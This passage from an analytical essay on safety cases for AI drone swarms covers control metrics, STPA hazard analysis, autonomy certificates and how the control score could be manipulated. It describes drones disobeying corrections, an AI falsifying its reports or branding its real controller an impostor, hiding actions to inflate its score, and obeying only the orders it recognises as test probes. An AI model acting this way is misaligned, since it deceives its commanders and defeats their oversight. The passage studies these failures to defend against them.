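At minute 28, the switching software would immediately restrict the drones. The safety case should change too, because the commander has seen a correction fail. Software like that planned for the nuclear inspection robot could mark the safety case's claim about corrections as "Reopened".

If the engineers count this correction as another test, they have one failure in 60. They can then be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 7.7%, which no longer supports the original claim. They would need 33 more successes to support that claim again, assuming they didn't change the drone. If they retrained its model, they would have to start the count again.

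The claim should stay open after the restrictions are eased. A belief reset may raise the score within five minutes, and the commander may reasonably let the mission continue under closer monitoring. But the reset does not explain why the drone disobeyed, and another drone with the same model might disobey too. Sahoo requires a review after any mission in which the score drops below 0.6. The engineers could keep the claim open until that review finds the cause.

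The false sensor data should also reopen the claim about beliefs. Chin and colleagues point out that people can often describe one failure in several ways. The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after a rubber seal failed in cold weather. The seal lacked the capacity to deal with the cold, but NASA's goal of frequent launches also conflicted with launching safely. An engineer who reopened only the claim about the seal would have missed the pressure to launch.

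### Searching for missing dimensions

Sahoo derived the six metrics from six abilities of modern AI agents, such as planning and using tools. A search that starts from the control loop finds different problems. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis technique built on the idea that accidents happen when a control structure fails to keep a system within safe limits. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI. It has four steps:

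1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure: who gives commands, what carries them out, and what information comes back.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. It might not come when necessary, come when it should not, come at the wrong time, or last for the wrong length of time.
4. Find scenarios that would cause each of these.

The third step reveals several gaps when applied to the commander's order to ignore the false target:

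| Unsafe command | Possible cause | Would the six metrics reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The order never comes | The commander needs the drone's images for another operation and does not want to interrupt it | Not as a failed correction, since n₂ covers only corrections that someone makes |
| A false order comes | The enemy imitates the commander | Not if the system records the order as genuine |
| The order comes too late | The drone acts in seconds and the commander in minutes | Not reliably, since n₂ measures the size of the change and not the delay |
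| The order ends too soon | The commander lifts it before anyone has removed the false data | Only once the drone returns to the target |

Delay matters even in Sahoo's scenario, where five minutes pass between the false data and the correction. A drone flying at 15 m/s could travel 4.5 km in that time.

Feedback from the drones can also be unreliable. Barrett and colleagues warn that an AI might falsify what it reports or claim that the real controller is an impostor. If the drones supply the data for the six metrics, a drone that hid some of its actions would raise its own score. The engineers could therefore add dimensions for response time, genuine commands, trustworthy feedback and the commander's readiness to intervene. To check the feedback, they could compare the drone's log with a separate record kept by the software that carries out its actions.

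Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that no hazard analysis is guaranteed to find every hazard. Their detailed list covers a human controlling a system that contains AI, but leaves out interactions between several AI agents. Sahoo's swarm metric fills part of that gap, so using both is better than choosing one.

STPA also draws attention to how controls often weaken slowly while nothing goes wrong, because people become complacent or their understanding of the system becomes outdated. The Nimrod's 30 years of successful flying led to similar complacency. A second-by-second score may miss this decline, so the safety case would also need regular audits of the commander's training, the thresholds and the costs assigned to actions.

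### Autonomy certificates

An outside body could use the safety case to limit what the drones may do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A third party would issue each certificate for a particular environment and technical specification (the model, its instructions and its tools). Other agents and developers could read the certificate before dealing with the agent.

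The levels in that paper depend on the user's role. An agent that asks before every important step has less autonomy than one whose user only watches, even if both use the same model. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts this distinction between autonomy and capability and concludes that capability benchmarks are not enough. Evaluators should also measure how much user involvement an agent requests.

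For the drones, the certificate and the score would do different jobs:

permitted autonomy = the lower of the certified maximum and the level that the current score allows.

A certificate might let the drones choose their own positions but never select a target for attack. At a score of 0.9 they could do everything the certificate allows, and at 0.5 they could take only reversible actions. Even a score of 1.0 would not let them select targets, so a drone that inflated its score could escape the restrictions of a low score but could not exceed its certificate.

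If the developers changed the model or added a tool, the certificate would no longer match the specification, and the assessor would have to decide which evidence still applied. The environment is harder to define. If the assessor had assumed reliable sensor data, the enemy's attack at minute 23 would put the drones outside their certified conditions, and someone would have to notice this. A certificate also contains no argument of its own, so it deserves trust only if the issuer has examined a safety case and is independent of the developer, which may be difficult to arrange for a secret military system.

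### Can the commander trust the score?

The third metric is precise but flawed, because it falls when a drone disagrees with the commander, even if the drone is right. A drone that only copied the commander's opinions would score 1.0 but be useless as a source of information. The engineers could test drones with planted facts that the commander has wrong, and reward a drone that reports the disagreement and then obeys. Sahoo's design already requires drones to flag disagreements, but the score counts reported and unreported disagreements the same way.

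Both the drones and the enemy might manipulate the score. A drone that could tell probes from real orders could obey only the probes, so Sahoo wants the two to be indistinguishable. An enemy might try to lower the score, because restricted drones are less useful. Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance". The attack in the scenario had this effect for about five minutes, whether or not the enemy intended it. Sahoo suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random within approved ranges. The proof about the switching software would then have to hold for every threshold in those ranges, and the assessor would still need to see the ranges.

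The dimensions also affect each other. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between alignment and variety, since tighter rules usually leave a system with fewer ways to respond. A drone that may take only reversible actions might be unable to move away from an attack. Adding checkpoints can also do harm. If the commander responds to a low score by doubling their frequency, a new set of eight summaries arrives every 7.5 minutes, but each set still takes 12 minutes to confirm. Telukunta and colleagues express this problem as a condition that engineers can test. People's capacity, multiplied by whatever tools extend it, must at least match the peak variety of the agents' behaviour.

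Telukunta and colleagues also report that 82% of documented failures of deployed AI agents involved more than one of their four layers. The figure depends on how they defined the layers, but it is a good reason not to test each dimension alone. The engineers could rehearse combinations, such as false data arriving during radio jamming while the commander is tired.

Taking the minimum hides how many dimensions are weak. A swarm with one metric at 0.58 and five at 1.0 gets the same score as a swarm with all six at 0.58, although the second is in much worse condition. Telukunta and colleagues use an index for organisations that gives the weakest layer most of the weight and the others the rest. With 60% on the minimum and 40% on the average, for example, the first swarm would score

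0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.93 = 0.72,

and the second would still score 0.58. This separates them, but it also lifts the first swarm out of the restricted level because its other metrics are good. It would be safer to keep the minimum for switching and show the commander all six metrics, with a stricter response when several are low.

Taking the minimum is also the wrong way to combine confidence in the seven claims, because the doubts about each can add up. If confidence in each claim is 95%, confidence that all seven hold could be as low as 65%. A high score during a mission does not change this, because a metric may stay high while the assumption behind it is false.

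Even perfect control would not make the drones safe. Sahoo requires drones to defer to an explicit order unless it violates built-in safety limits, so a swarm that scored 1.0 on every dimension would still carry out a mistaken order within those limits. The safety case would therefore need a separate branch about the commander's decisions, with evidence such as training records, rules on which orders need a second person's approval, and tests of the built-in limits.
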